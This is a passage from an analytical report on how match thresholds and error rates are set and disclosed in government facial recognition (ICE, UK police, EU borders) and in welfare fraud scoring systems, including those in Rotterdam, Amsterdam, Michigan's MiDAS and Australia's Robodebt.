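ICE could argue that a birth certificate has no photograph and may belong to someone else, which is a good reason to check it but not to ignore it. In an invented example, agents scan 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are non-citizens in the database. The app correctly identifies 900 of them and gives a stranger's name for 90 of the other 9,000 people, so 91% of its matches are right. If 60% of the wrongly matched people show a US birth certificate, and 2% of the correctly matched people show a forged or borrowed one, then 72 matched people show a certificate, and the app has misidentified 54 of them, or three quarters.

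The result depends on how common false certificates are. If 20% of the correctly matched people had one, the app would be correct for about 77% of the people who showed a certificate. An agent who ignored the certificate would still be wrong almost a quarter of the time, when calling the registry that issued it might have settled the matter.

A correct match doesn't settle someone's immigration status either. It connects a face to a record that may be out of date, for instance because the person has since become a citizen, and no threshold can prevent that kind of mistake.

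The government has given outsiders little to check. CBP confirmed that its agents use the app, but DHS declined to confirm or deny "law enforcement capabilities or methods". According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), the app required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP judged existing documents sufficient. In January 2026, eight months after the app went into use, DHS still listed the app's testing and appeal process as in progress. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS filled in most such entries for its high-impact systems in July.

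Nine Democratic senators urged ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over it, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that advises immigrants.

### An instruction instead of a score

DHS is also extending face scanning to local police who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on Mobile Identify, a CBP app for these officers. After a scan, the app shows an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go.

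Another privacy document describes an "ICE Task Force Module", which could reach more than 1,000 local agencies. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the module would compare faces with more than 250 million DHS and State Department visa records and reply with a text message on whether to detain. Biometric Update believes the module is Mobile Fortify under another name, while Cox treats it as a second app. Press reports in June 2026 called the module a plan, but the privacy document gives a launch date of September 2025, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some forces already have it.

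Jeffrey wanted experts to report probabilities. These apps instead give the officer on the street, who can see the person and hear their explanation, an instruction based on somebody else's threshold, with no probability or score. This can be defended because local officers have little training in immigration law and might misread a score, and a message not to detain could spare someone a night in a cell. But the message can be no more reliable than the match behind it. Someone born a US citizen should not appear in visa records, so any match for that person would be false.

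Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that the privacy document was "embarrassingly cursory" and ignored the harm false matches would cause if thousands of local officers acted on them.

### Cameras at a Welsh port

Britain's Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, publishes its match threshold. It has been testing live facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin, to find people who return in breach of a deportation order. Its watchlists can also include people wanted for immigration crimes.

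The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.64 for deployments led by Immigration Enforcement. The senior responsible officer has also endorsed the College of Policing's ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. The 0.64 figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software, which produced no false alerts at that setting. The policy notes that the false alert rate was therefore the same for every race, age and gender, but only because every rate was zero. The test can't show how false alerts would be distributed across these groups if they occurred.

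The 0.64 threshold limits false alerts much more strictly than the ceiling does. In the laboratory's test, even a looser setting of 0.60 produced only one false alert per 6,000 people with 10,000 images on the watchlist, while the ceiling would allow six. The ceiling therefore places almost no limit on how the agency uses this software.

Several people have some control over the threshold. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), the authorising officer, a middle-ranking civil servant, confirms a minimum threshold for each deployment. A director can veto the deployment but doesn't authorise it. Police engineers set up the equipment because a police force supplies it. During a deployment, the operator can also change the threshold for a single watchlist image, as long as the system stays within one false alert per 1,000 people. The procedure doesn't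 make clear whether the operator may go below the minimum. If so, the false alert rate would be the only numerical limit left, and the operator could set the threshold well below 0.64 without exceeding it.

The policy prescribes a threshold of 0.64, but the procedure requires one "above 0.64", which, read strictly, excludes 0.64 itself. This is probably loose drafting. A more serious weakness is that neither document ties the threshold to NEC's software. If a force that uses Corsight's software supplied the cameras, 0.64 would be a different and probably stricter setting. Essex has already shown how easily a threshold can be carried over from one product to another.

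The results so far can't show whether 0.64 is a good choice. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025, leading to one arrest and no false alerts. With no errors in 7,500 faces, the underlying false-alert rate could still be as high as about one in 2,500. At the laboratory's rate, a threshold of 0.60 would probably have produced no false alerts either, because fewer than one would be expected from a crowd and watchlists of that size.

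The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the trials scanned more than 10,000 faces in total and produced two alerts, while the watchlist grew from 1,942 people to 6,535. The six days in November cost £50,000. Perhaps hardly anyone on the list took those ferries, or perhaps the cameras missed some who did. The policy allows staff to walk past the cameras as test subjects, which would help to answer this, but the table in the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) doesn't show how many of them the system recognised.

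The table records a correct alert on the evening of 27 November that led officers to intervene but not to arrest anyone. Under the procedure, a police officer compares the images, then an immigration officer does, and a second immigration officer approaches the passenger to establish identity, nationality and legal status. An alert must not lead automatically to an approach. These checks make a false alert much less harmful than a false "definitive" match on a phone, and they would justify a lower threshold if the agency found that it was missing people.

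### Error limits in European law

EU law sets error rates for the Entry/Exit System, which records when short-stay visitors from non-EU countries cross the EU's external borders. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) fixes a rate of false matches for each kind of check, then limits how many true matches the system may miss at that rate.

| Check | False matches | True matches missed |
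| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one, face | 0.05% | Under 1% |
| One-to-one, fingerprints | 0.05% | Under 0.5% |
| Database search, fingerprints | 0.1% | Under 1.5% |
| Database search, face and fingerprints | 0.1% | Under 1% |

The 0.1% rate for searches is the same as the British ceiling, but a system that found no one would meet the British ceiling, whereas the EU system must also find at least 98.5% of the registered people it searches for. Software that isn't accurate enough to meet both EU limits fails whatever the threshold.

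The Commission decides how many errors are acceptable, and engineers look for a score threshold that keeps errors within that limit. The Commission's decision refers to "agreed matching score thresholds" without giving them or naming who agrees them. eu-LISA, the EU agency that develops and runs the system, presumably works them out with its contractors. If they change the algorithm, the scores will change, but the legal limits on errors will still apply.

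eu-LISA must also measure the error rates at least monthly, on real travellers. To count false matches, the system takes a traveller whose identity it has just verified, leaves that person's own records out of the database, and searches for them. Anyone it returns must be the wrong person. To count misses, it leaves the records in and checks whether the search finds them. This is far better than a single laboratory test, because it uses the images that border guards really take and the database at its current size. British police could test their national database in much the same way.

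The law defines the false positive rate less carefully, as the proportion of returned matches that do not belong to the traveller. The measurement procedure instead tests the FPIR as engineers normally use the term, which is the proportion of searches for people not in the database that wrongly return a match. Suppose a million new visitors arrive and 1,000 of them have registered before under another name. A system performing exactly at the limits for a search with face and fingerprints would find 990 of the 1,000 and wrongly match 999 of the others. It would meet the limit as the procedure measures it, even though about half of its matches would be wrong. The legal definition would allow only about one wrong match.

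A border guard who knew only the 0.1% figure might treat a match as almost certain proof of a false identity. The limits are also averages across all travellers. The decision sets no separate limits by race, sex or age, so the system could meet the overall limits while making most of its errors in one group.

The system must offer at least one search setting that meets the performance requirements, but it may also offer stricter or less strict ones, so not every search has to meet the requirements. The decision doesn't specify who chooses the setting at a particular border post.

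Police searches have the loosest rules. For ordinary border purposes, the system can search by fingerprints, or by fingerprints and face together, but not by face alone. Police investigating terrorism or other serious crimes may search by face alone, and for those searches the decision sets no error rate and limits only the length of the candidate list. An officer can see the 200 closest faces and, after confirming that none of them is the right person, 200 more. All of these candidates will be the wrong people if the suspect has never registered at an EU border.

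## How do welfare agencies decide whose claim to investigate or stop?

A welfare agency can set its cut-off by weighing possible errors against each other, as the expected-cost rule recommends, or by how many claims its staff can investigate. Under the second method, called a capacity cut-off, the agency ranks claims by risk score and investigates the highest-scoring ones first until its staff run out of time.

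### When the staff numbers change

Suppose a model ranks 10,000 benefit claims. Half of the 250 highest-ranked claims are wrong, as are 30% of the next 250 and 15% of the 500 after that. Each investigator can examine 50 claims a year.

| Investigators | Claims examined | Chance of error in the lowest group examined | Wrong claims found | Sound claims examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 250 | 50% | 125 | 125 |
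| 10 | 500 | 30% | 200 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 15% | 275 | 725 |

If the agency thinks missing a wrong claim is four times as bad as investigating a sound one, it should examine any claim with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. That means the 500 highest-ranked claims, which takes ten investigators. If the agency instead examines as many claims as its staff can handle, hiring ten more investigators will lead it to examine another 500, of which 425 will be sound. A woman ranked 700th, whom the agency left alone last year, will now be investigated, even though her claim and score are the same and nobody has changed their mind about how much evidence justifies an investigation.

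The cut-off also moves when the number of claims changes. If a recession doubles the caseload and the agency hires nobody, a score that led to an investigation last year may be too low to lead to one this year.

An agency with too few staff is right to start with the riskiest claims. But if it has more staff than good cases, it will end up investigating weak ones too. It could avoid this by also setting a minimum probability and investigating only the claims that meet it, as staffing allows.

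### Rotterdam's ranked list

Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients this way from 2017 to 2021, using a model it built with the consulting firm Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city after almost two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, based on 315 pieces of information that included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It calculated the score using 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions and correcting for the mistakes of the trees before it.

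The city ranked about 30,000 recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores, rather than everyone above a fixed score. Some investigations involved only document checks, but others included home visits in which officials reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

The city government's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) explains that the welfare department agreed each year with the elected city council how many recipients to reinvestigate. The department selected some at random or by theme, and took others from the top of the model's list. By agreeing on the number of investigations, politicians also influenced the cut-off. A council that asks for more investigations lowers the probability of error that justifies one, and it can do so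 without discussing that probability.

According to Gemeente Rotterdam's draft final report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team wanted to keep false positives low because the department had few investigators, and it accepted that more wrong claims would go undetected as a result. The team also aimed to reduce the burden on honest recipients, but it based its argument about where to set the threshold on staff time.

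### Did the ranking work?

One of the best early versions of the model was tested on historical cases, in which 49% of people had a wrong claim. That share was high because past investigators had mostly acted on tips and other warning signs. Earlier random samples had put the rate among all recipients at 10 to 25%. Of the 500 people the model ranked highest, 90% had received too much benefit, as had 68% of the top 3,000. The rate among the 2,500 people ranked below the top 500 was therefore about 64%, which is the figure that matters when deciding whether to extend the list from 500 to 3,000 people.

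In 2017 Rotterdam ran a much better test. Investigators examined 151 people drawn at random from the 1,000 highest scores and 101 drawn at random from all recipients, without knowing who belonged to which group. They ended a benefit or demanded money back in 40% of the high-scoring cases and 31% of the cases drawn from all recipients. If the model had been useless, a gap that large would still have appeared about 13% of the time. The difference was clearer for ended benefits alone, at 23% of the high-scoring group and 9% of the other, while almost the same share of each group had to repay money. The city concluded that the model worked and was ready for large-scale use.

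The city had already investigated all 151 high-scoring people before, compared with 31% of the random group. A system like this can keep sending investigators back to the same people. High scorers were also more likely to have left welfare for a job or a course before the city could examine them in the pilot, so the model may partly have been picking out people who were about to stop claiming anyway.

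The last version of the model, used in 2020 and 2021, was 50% better than picking people at random, according to the city's own evaluation. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken the rules, deliberately or not. If the evaluation held up in practice, about 32% of the people the model selected would have broken the rules, and about two in three would have been investigated although they had followed them. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since the model would find more rule-breaking than random selection, but a 32% chance of rule-breaking is a weak reason to search someone's home.

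The people near the top of the list were often vulnerable. When Lighthouse Reports changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, people were 2.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off as when everyone had good Dutch. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man. Being young raised the score more than anything else, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. The city didn't release the results of the investigations, so Lighthouse Reports couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores also had more wrong claims.

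Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but never used it. In 2021 *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that responsibility for the algorithm was poorly organised and that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices. The city suspended the model that year, after its own checks found bias it couldn't remove.

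Rotterdam then went back to random selection. In January 2023 it was developing a replacement, trained only on the results of random checks so that old suspicions wouldn't carry over. That September, the city answered "no" when asked whether it was working, or had worked, on a new version of the controversial algorithm (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the city regarded the replacement as a different algorithm.

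### Amsterdam's fixed score

In Amsterdam, caseworkers decide which new welfare applications to send to investigators. More than half of the resulting investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city tried to improve on this with Smart Check, a screening model meant to flag fewer people and be right more often. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

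Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It used a type of model whose predictions are easier for people to understand. It flagged everyone who scored above 0.56 rather than ranking applicants against one another. One employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for the system.

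A fixed cutoff score protects applicants from changes in staffing, but it works only if scores mean the same thing in practice as they did in training. More than half of the past cases used to train Smart Check had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate would convert a score of 0.56 to a real probability of about 9%. Ranking applicants would have avoided this problem, because inflating everyone's score doesn't change their order.

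The city put a lot of thought into fairness. Lighthouse Reports also analysed this model and compared the results of the model's first version for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

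The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the third measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the last measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the third focused too narrowly on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports explains this choice at length but gives no reason for the 0.56.

To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This removed most of the difference between the two groups in testing, but made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly.

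### Why Amsterdam stopped

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The bias returned, but now the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this may have been chance, since 1,600 applications don't leave many wrong flags in each group. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

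Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, and that the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. If so, needless investigations must have increased. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed this part of the problem. The base-rate calculation supports this view. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and a higher threshold might not have removed it.

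Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city council had only learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. It agreed with Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

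In March 2022, an advisory council that included benefit recipients called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A more accurate model would not have fully answered that objection, because it would still have had to process the personal data of the other 97%.

Bias remained after Amsterdam ended the pilot, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told journalists for the Pulitzer Center report that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. He is right, though an applicant can probably challenge a caseworker's error more easily than a score.

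### National systems in Britain and Denmark

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and an advance is a loan to cover that period. A needless check can therefore delay money for someone who has none.

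In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The February 2024 analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision on payment. That decision can prevent the wrongful refusal of an advance, but only after the claimant has had to wait. The department had not yet analysed the results by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

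A data unit in Denmark's benefits administration runs several fraud models and passes flagged cases to local authorities. Copenhagen selects only 13% of these cases for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Cases in effect face two cut-offs, one in the national model and a much stricter one in Copenhagen. The low figure could mean that most of the flags are poor, or that Copenhagen has too few investigators. Only the first would be a reason to raise the national threshold.

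### Fraud findings without an investigator

In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, a high score led to an investigation, but in Michigan a computer system called MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without one. The state's unemployment agency used it from October 2013 to August 2015 to compare what claimants had reported with employers' records. When the two didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who didn't reply within ten days could automatically receive a fraud finding, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using after finding work.

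The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. Together, these are about 44,000 false accusations, close to the 40,000 that the Pulitzer Center report gives. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors considerably, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations.

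If 15% of fraud findings are correct, the expected-cost rule supports acting on them only if missing a fraud is nearly six times as bad as wrongly punishing an honest person. A legislature seems unlikely to vote for that ratio, but Michigan's agency in effect adopted it by treating a mismatch and an unanswered letter as proof of fraud.

Failing to answer an agency's letter is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose an agency finds 1,000 mismatches, 200 of which are real overpayments, and writes to each person. If 40% of the overpaid people and 30% of the others don't reply, the agency hears nothing from 80 people who owe money and 240 who don't. Someone who doesn't reply therefore has a 25% chance of owing money, only slightly higher than the 20% chance for everyone who was sent a letter.

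### Robodebt's averages

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Robodebt, the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that began in 2015, applied a simple rule, without machine learning or a risk score. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

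Benefits in Australia depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so averaging income over the year can give a badly wrong result. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. She owes nothing, but averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, averaging produces a debt of A$175 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total.

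The government then told people to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, it could use the average to calculate what they owed. Staff had looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year before the scheme, but afterwards the government sent about that many letters a week. The number of staff had been a crude limit on how many mismatches were pursued, and automation removed that limit without replacing it with a standard of evidence.

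The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it couldn't base a debt on averaged income alone. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

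The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule rather than a learned score, but it still had a threshold. A large enough gap between a person's averaged and reported income could lead to a debt, and officials did not first establish how often such a gap meant that someone had been overpaid. The gap was a reasonable basis for asking people about their income, but the government also used it to demand thousands of dollars, which the gap alone did not justify. An agency can make the same mistake with a learned model if it never checks how often a high score indicates an overpayment.

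### The case for scoring claims

Welfare agencies have to check claims because they spend public money and because people who find out late that they were overpaid can owe a great deal. Rotterdam argued that finding errors sooner makes the outcome less unpleasant for the recipient. Older methods of checking were also intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every applicant.

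The extent of benefit fraud is disputed. Consulting firms, which often sell the software, put it at close to 5% of benefit spending, while some national audit offices estimate 0.2 to 0.4%, according to Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam's figure of 21% counts people instead of money and includes honest mistakes. An agency that treats 21% as the fraud rate will overstate the harm of missed cases and set its cut-off too low.

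There is a strong case that random checks are fair, because everyone has the same chance of being investigated. They also provide the only unbiased measure of how many claims are wrong. But most of the people they select have done nothing wrong. In Rotterdam's pilot, 69% of the random investigations led to no repayment or loss of benefit, compared with 60% of those chosen by the model. If that difference is real, choosing 1,000 people with the model instead of at random would lead to about 100 fewer needless investigations.

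A model can also reduce the total number of investigations, as Amsterdam hoped, but only if the agency stops once it has found a set number of wrong claims. At the pilot's rates, finding 300 would take about 980 random investigations or 740 chosen by the model, and fruitless investigations would fall from about 680 to 440. Rotterdam fixed the number of investigations in advance, so with a better model, investigators would have found more wrong claims but investigated just as many people each year.

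## Who gets to see the error rates?

Rotterdam learned something about its fraud model by also investigating people chosen at random, but it never gave journalists the results of the investigations the model prompted. With other systems, too, people's roles determine how much they can learn about the mistakes.

| Who | What they usually see | What they usually don't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Its own tests at many thresholds | What happened after an alert, unless the customer shares it |
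| Police force or agency | Alerts and what came of them | The people it missed, unless it runs tests |
| Operator | The images behind one alert | How often similar alerts are wrong |
| Regulator | What agencies report and audits uncover | Problems that nobody mentions |
| Court | Evidence from the two sides | A face search that neither side relies on |
| Public | Published totals | Individual scores, and often the threshold |
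| Person flagged | An officer's explanation, if there is a stop | The score, the threshold and sometimes the search itself |

British police treat a retrospective facial recognition match as intelligence rather than evidence, so prosecutors can build a case on what officers found afterwards. A judge may never learn that a face search led police to the suspect, let alone how often such searches return the wrong person.

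The person flagged has the least information. SE Londoner reports that live cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson in London in February 2024, and that officers held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents. Someone wrongly matched in a retrospective search may not even know that police have their photograph. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found police had kept custody images they should have deleted.

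### One in 300,000 or one in 200?

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that time the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The force advertises a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is ten false alerts divided by three million faces. As a share of all alerts, the rate is about 0.5%.

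Both figures are correct. A passer-by who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag them by mistake needs the 0.0003% figure, or about one in 300,000, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the 0.5% figure, or about one in 200. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner also used faces as the denominator, citing 12 false alerts from over three million faces.

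An error rate of 0.5% per alert is very good, but a low error rate per face doesn't guarantee a low one per alert. At the College of Policing's ceiling of 0.1% per face, three million faces would have produced about 3,000 false alerts. Since the Met had 2,067 correct alerts, 59% of all alerts would have been wrong, but the force could still have said its cameras were wrong about only one face in a thousand.

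The share of alerts that are false can mislead too. SE Londoner reports that it fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false. The share also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras, so better matching may explain only part of the fall.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. Police made 962 arrests from the 2,077 alerts, or 46%. But the other alerts aren't necessarily errors, because the watchlist includes people whom officers only want to check on. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The cameras may have identified all 30 correctly. It's fair to ask whether the other 27 belonged on a watchlist, but that is a separate question from where to set the threshold.

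POST's briefing repeats the Met's figures and attributes them to a threshold of 0.6. According to Jacques, the force typically uses 0.64 and 0.6 is its minimum, so the figures mostly show how the system performs at thresholds above 0.6.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether that is right depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If a quarter were Black and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten people flagged would be Black about once in 2,400 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. At the usual 5% significance level, the Met's statement holds only if at least about 44% of the passers-by were Black, unless the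 force used some other comparison. The force could check by estimating the ethnic mix of the crowd at a sample of deployments.

The harm from these ten mistakes was small. Officers didn't stop four of the people. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them.

### The people the cameras missed

Neither the 0.0003% nor the 0.5% includes wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. If the system found 89% of the wanted people who walked past, as NEC's software did in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.6, it made 2,067 correct alerts and missed about 255 people. If it found only half, it missed 2,067. The Met's published figures would be the same in both cases.

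Forces can measure misses by putting staff on a test watchlist and having them walk past the cameras, as the College of Policing advises, but small tests give only a rough answer. If 18 of 20 volunteers trigger an alert, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If 180 of 200 do, the range is about 85% to 94%. To compare two ethnic groups with that precision, a force needs about 200 volunteers from each. The volunteers' photographs should also be as old and as low in quality as those on a real watchlist.

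If the force keeps every volunteer's score, including those below the threshold, it can calculate the detection rate at any setting from a single exercise.

The College requires forces to report both the detection rate and the false alert rate to the senior responsible officer. The public usually sees only figures on false alerts, as in the Home Office table for Holyhead.

### Why experience doesn't reveal the misses

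An agency normally learns the outcome of a case only if it acted on that case. Suppose a welfare agency scores 10,000 claims, investigates the 500 that exceed its threshold, and finds errors in 200 of them. It knows that 40% of its flags were correct, but not how many of the other 9,500 claims also contain errors.

If it then investigates 200 unflagged claims at random and finds ten wrong, it can estimate that about 5% of all unflagged claims, or 475, are wrong. That means the model caught about 30% of the wrong claims (200 of 675). The sample is small, so the number missed could plausibly be between 230 and 860, but even that range is much better than no estimate.

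The same gap in the records makes it much easier to evaluate a higher threshold than a lower one. Suppose 100 of the Met's correct alerts and six of its false ones scored between 0.64 and 0.66. The force could work out from its records that a threshold of 0.66 would have avoided six false alerts and lost 100 correct ones. It could then ask whether a false alert is 17 times as bad as a miss. But it couldn't use those records to evaluate 0.60 if the system never raised alerts for faces that scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

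Test data can fill that gap, because the testers know who everyone is and can apply several thresholds to the same footage. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) notes that in the laboratory's test of NEC's software, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.56 raised the number of Black people wrongly flagged from four to 22. Without such a test, the Met could have learned this only by using the lower threshold on the public.

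Random checks suit welfare better than policing. A city can examine 200 randomly chosen claims, but if one passer-by in 2,500 is wanted, officers would have to stop thousands of people to find a few the cameras had missed. Testing the cameras on volunteers is a much better way to measure misses in the street.

### What the regulator didn't know

For the Police National Database, the government had good test data but was slow to share it. The Home Office saw the first signs of bias in March 2024, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of it about 20 months later. In the ICO statement, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". During those months, police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again, and the regulator had no chance to question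 that decision at the time.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the failures had been known for some time but not disclosed to the affected communities or leading organisations in the sector (APCC, 2025). There was no evidence of harm in any individual case, which the association attributed to luck rather than design.

After the test became public, the Home Office still wouldn't say which threshold police use, so outsiders couldn't tell which results applied. The government's *Summary* refers only to "the operational setting used by police".

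Britain also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of the tools they use in decisions about people. It is compulsory for central government departments but not for police forces, and no record appears to give a threshold for police face matching. The Holyhead table gives the threshold for every deployment, though it isn't one of these records.

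The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body would be more useful if agencies had to give it their test results as soon as they received them.

### A complete inventory without error rates

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems at least once a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found fault with the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inventory. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO told the department to add missing information. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it found that one of the inventory's two cybersecurity entries wasn't AI.

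In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That finding didn't establish whether any of the listed systems were accurate.

The entry for ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, shows how little the required disclosures can reveal. In January, DHS listed monitoring of the app as in progress. In an update dated 12 June, it wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no monitoring results or performance rate. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the department has failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

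Some information has disappeared. FedScoop reports that Customs and Border Protection decided an app for checking travellers' identities was no longer "high-impact", the category with the strictest safeguards, and erased the details of how it managed the risks. It gave no reason. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond, on a scale of one to five. An outside expert guessed that the score hadn't worked as the agency intended, but public records neither confirm nor refute this.

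The rules behind the inventory are also loose. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses missing from public reporting without formal justification. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance no longer explicitly requires agencies to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a policy that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including a ban on a particular use.

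The department can track errors when it wants to. After GAO's 2024 review, its cybersecurity agency began measuring false detections by a tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats, and analysts check the figures on a dashboard every month. If anyone has measured the same kind of figure for Mobile Fortify, ICE could publish it.

### Would publishing the threshold help people evade it?

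Agencies can argue that if they publish a threshold, people will learn to stay below it. For a simple fraud rule, this is a good argument. If an agency announces that it investigates anyone whose reported income is more than £500 below their tax record, a dishonest claimant can safely hide £499. Random checks below the cut-off would reduce the temptation, but the agency would still have good reason to keep the figure secret.

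A learned model is harder to exploit. A claimant who knew that Amsterdam flagged applications above 0.56 couldn't work out their own score without the model. Knowing which answers raise the score would help them much more, but an agency can keep that secret while publishing the threshold. It can also publish how many of its flags were wrong, since that would give almost no help to someone trying to cheat.

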